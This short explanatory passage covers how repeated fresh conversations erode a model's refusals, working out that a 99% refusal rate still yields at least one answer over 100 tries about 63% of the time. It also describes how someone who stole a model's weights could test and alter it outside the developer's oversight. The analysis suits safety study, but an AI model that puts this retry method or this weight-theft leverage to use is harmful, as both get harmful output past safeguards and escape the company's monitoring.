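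Ordinary users have a weaker form of the power to rewind, since they can start a new conversation at any time. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, independently in each conversation, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The model has no access to the earlier attempts unless someone gives it a record of them, although the company can look for repeated attempts in its logs.

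A thief who copied the model's parameters could save and restore the model, test changes to its input and alter its parameters, just as the developer can, but out of the company's sight.
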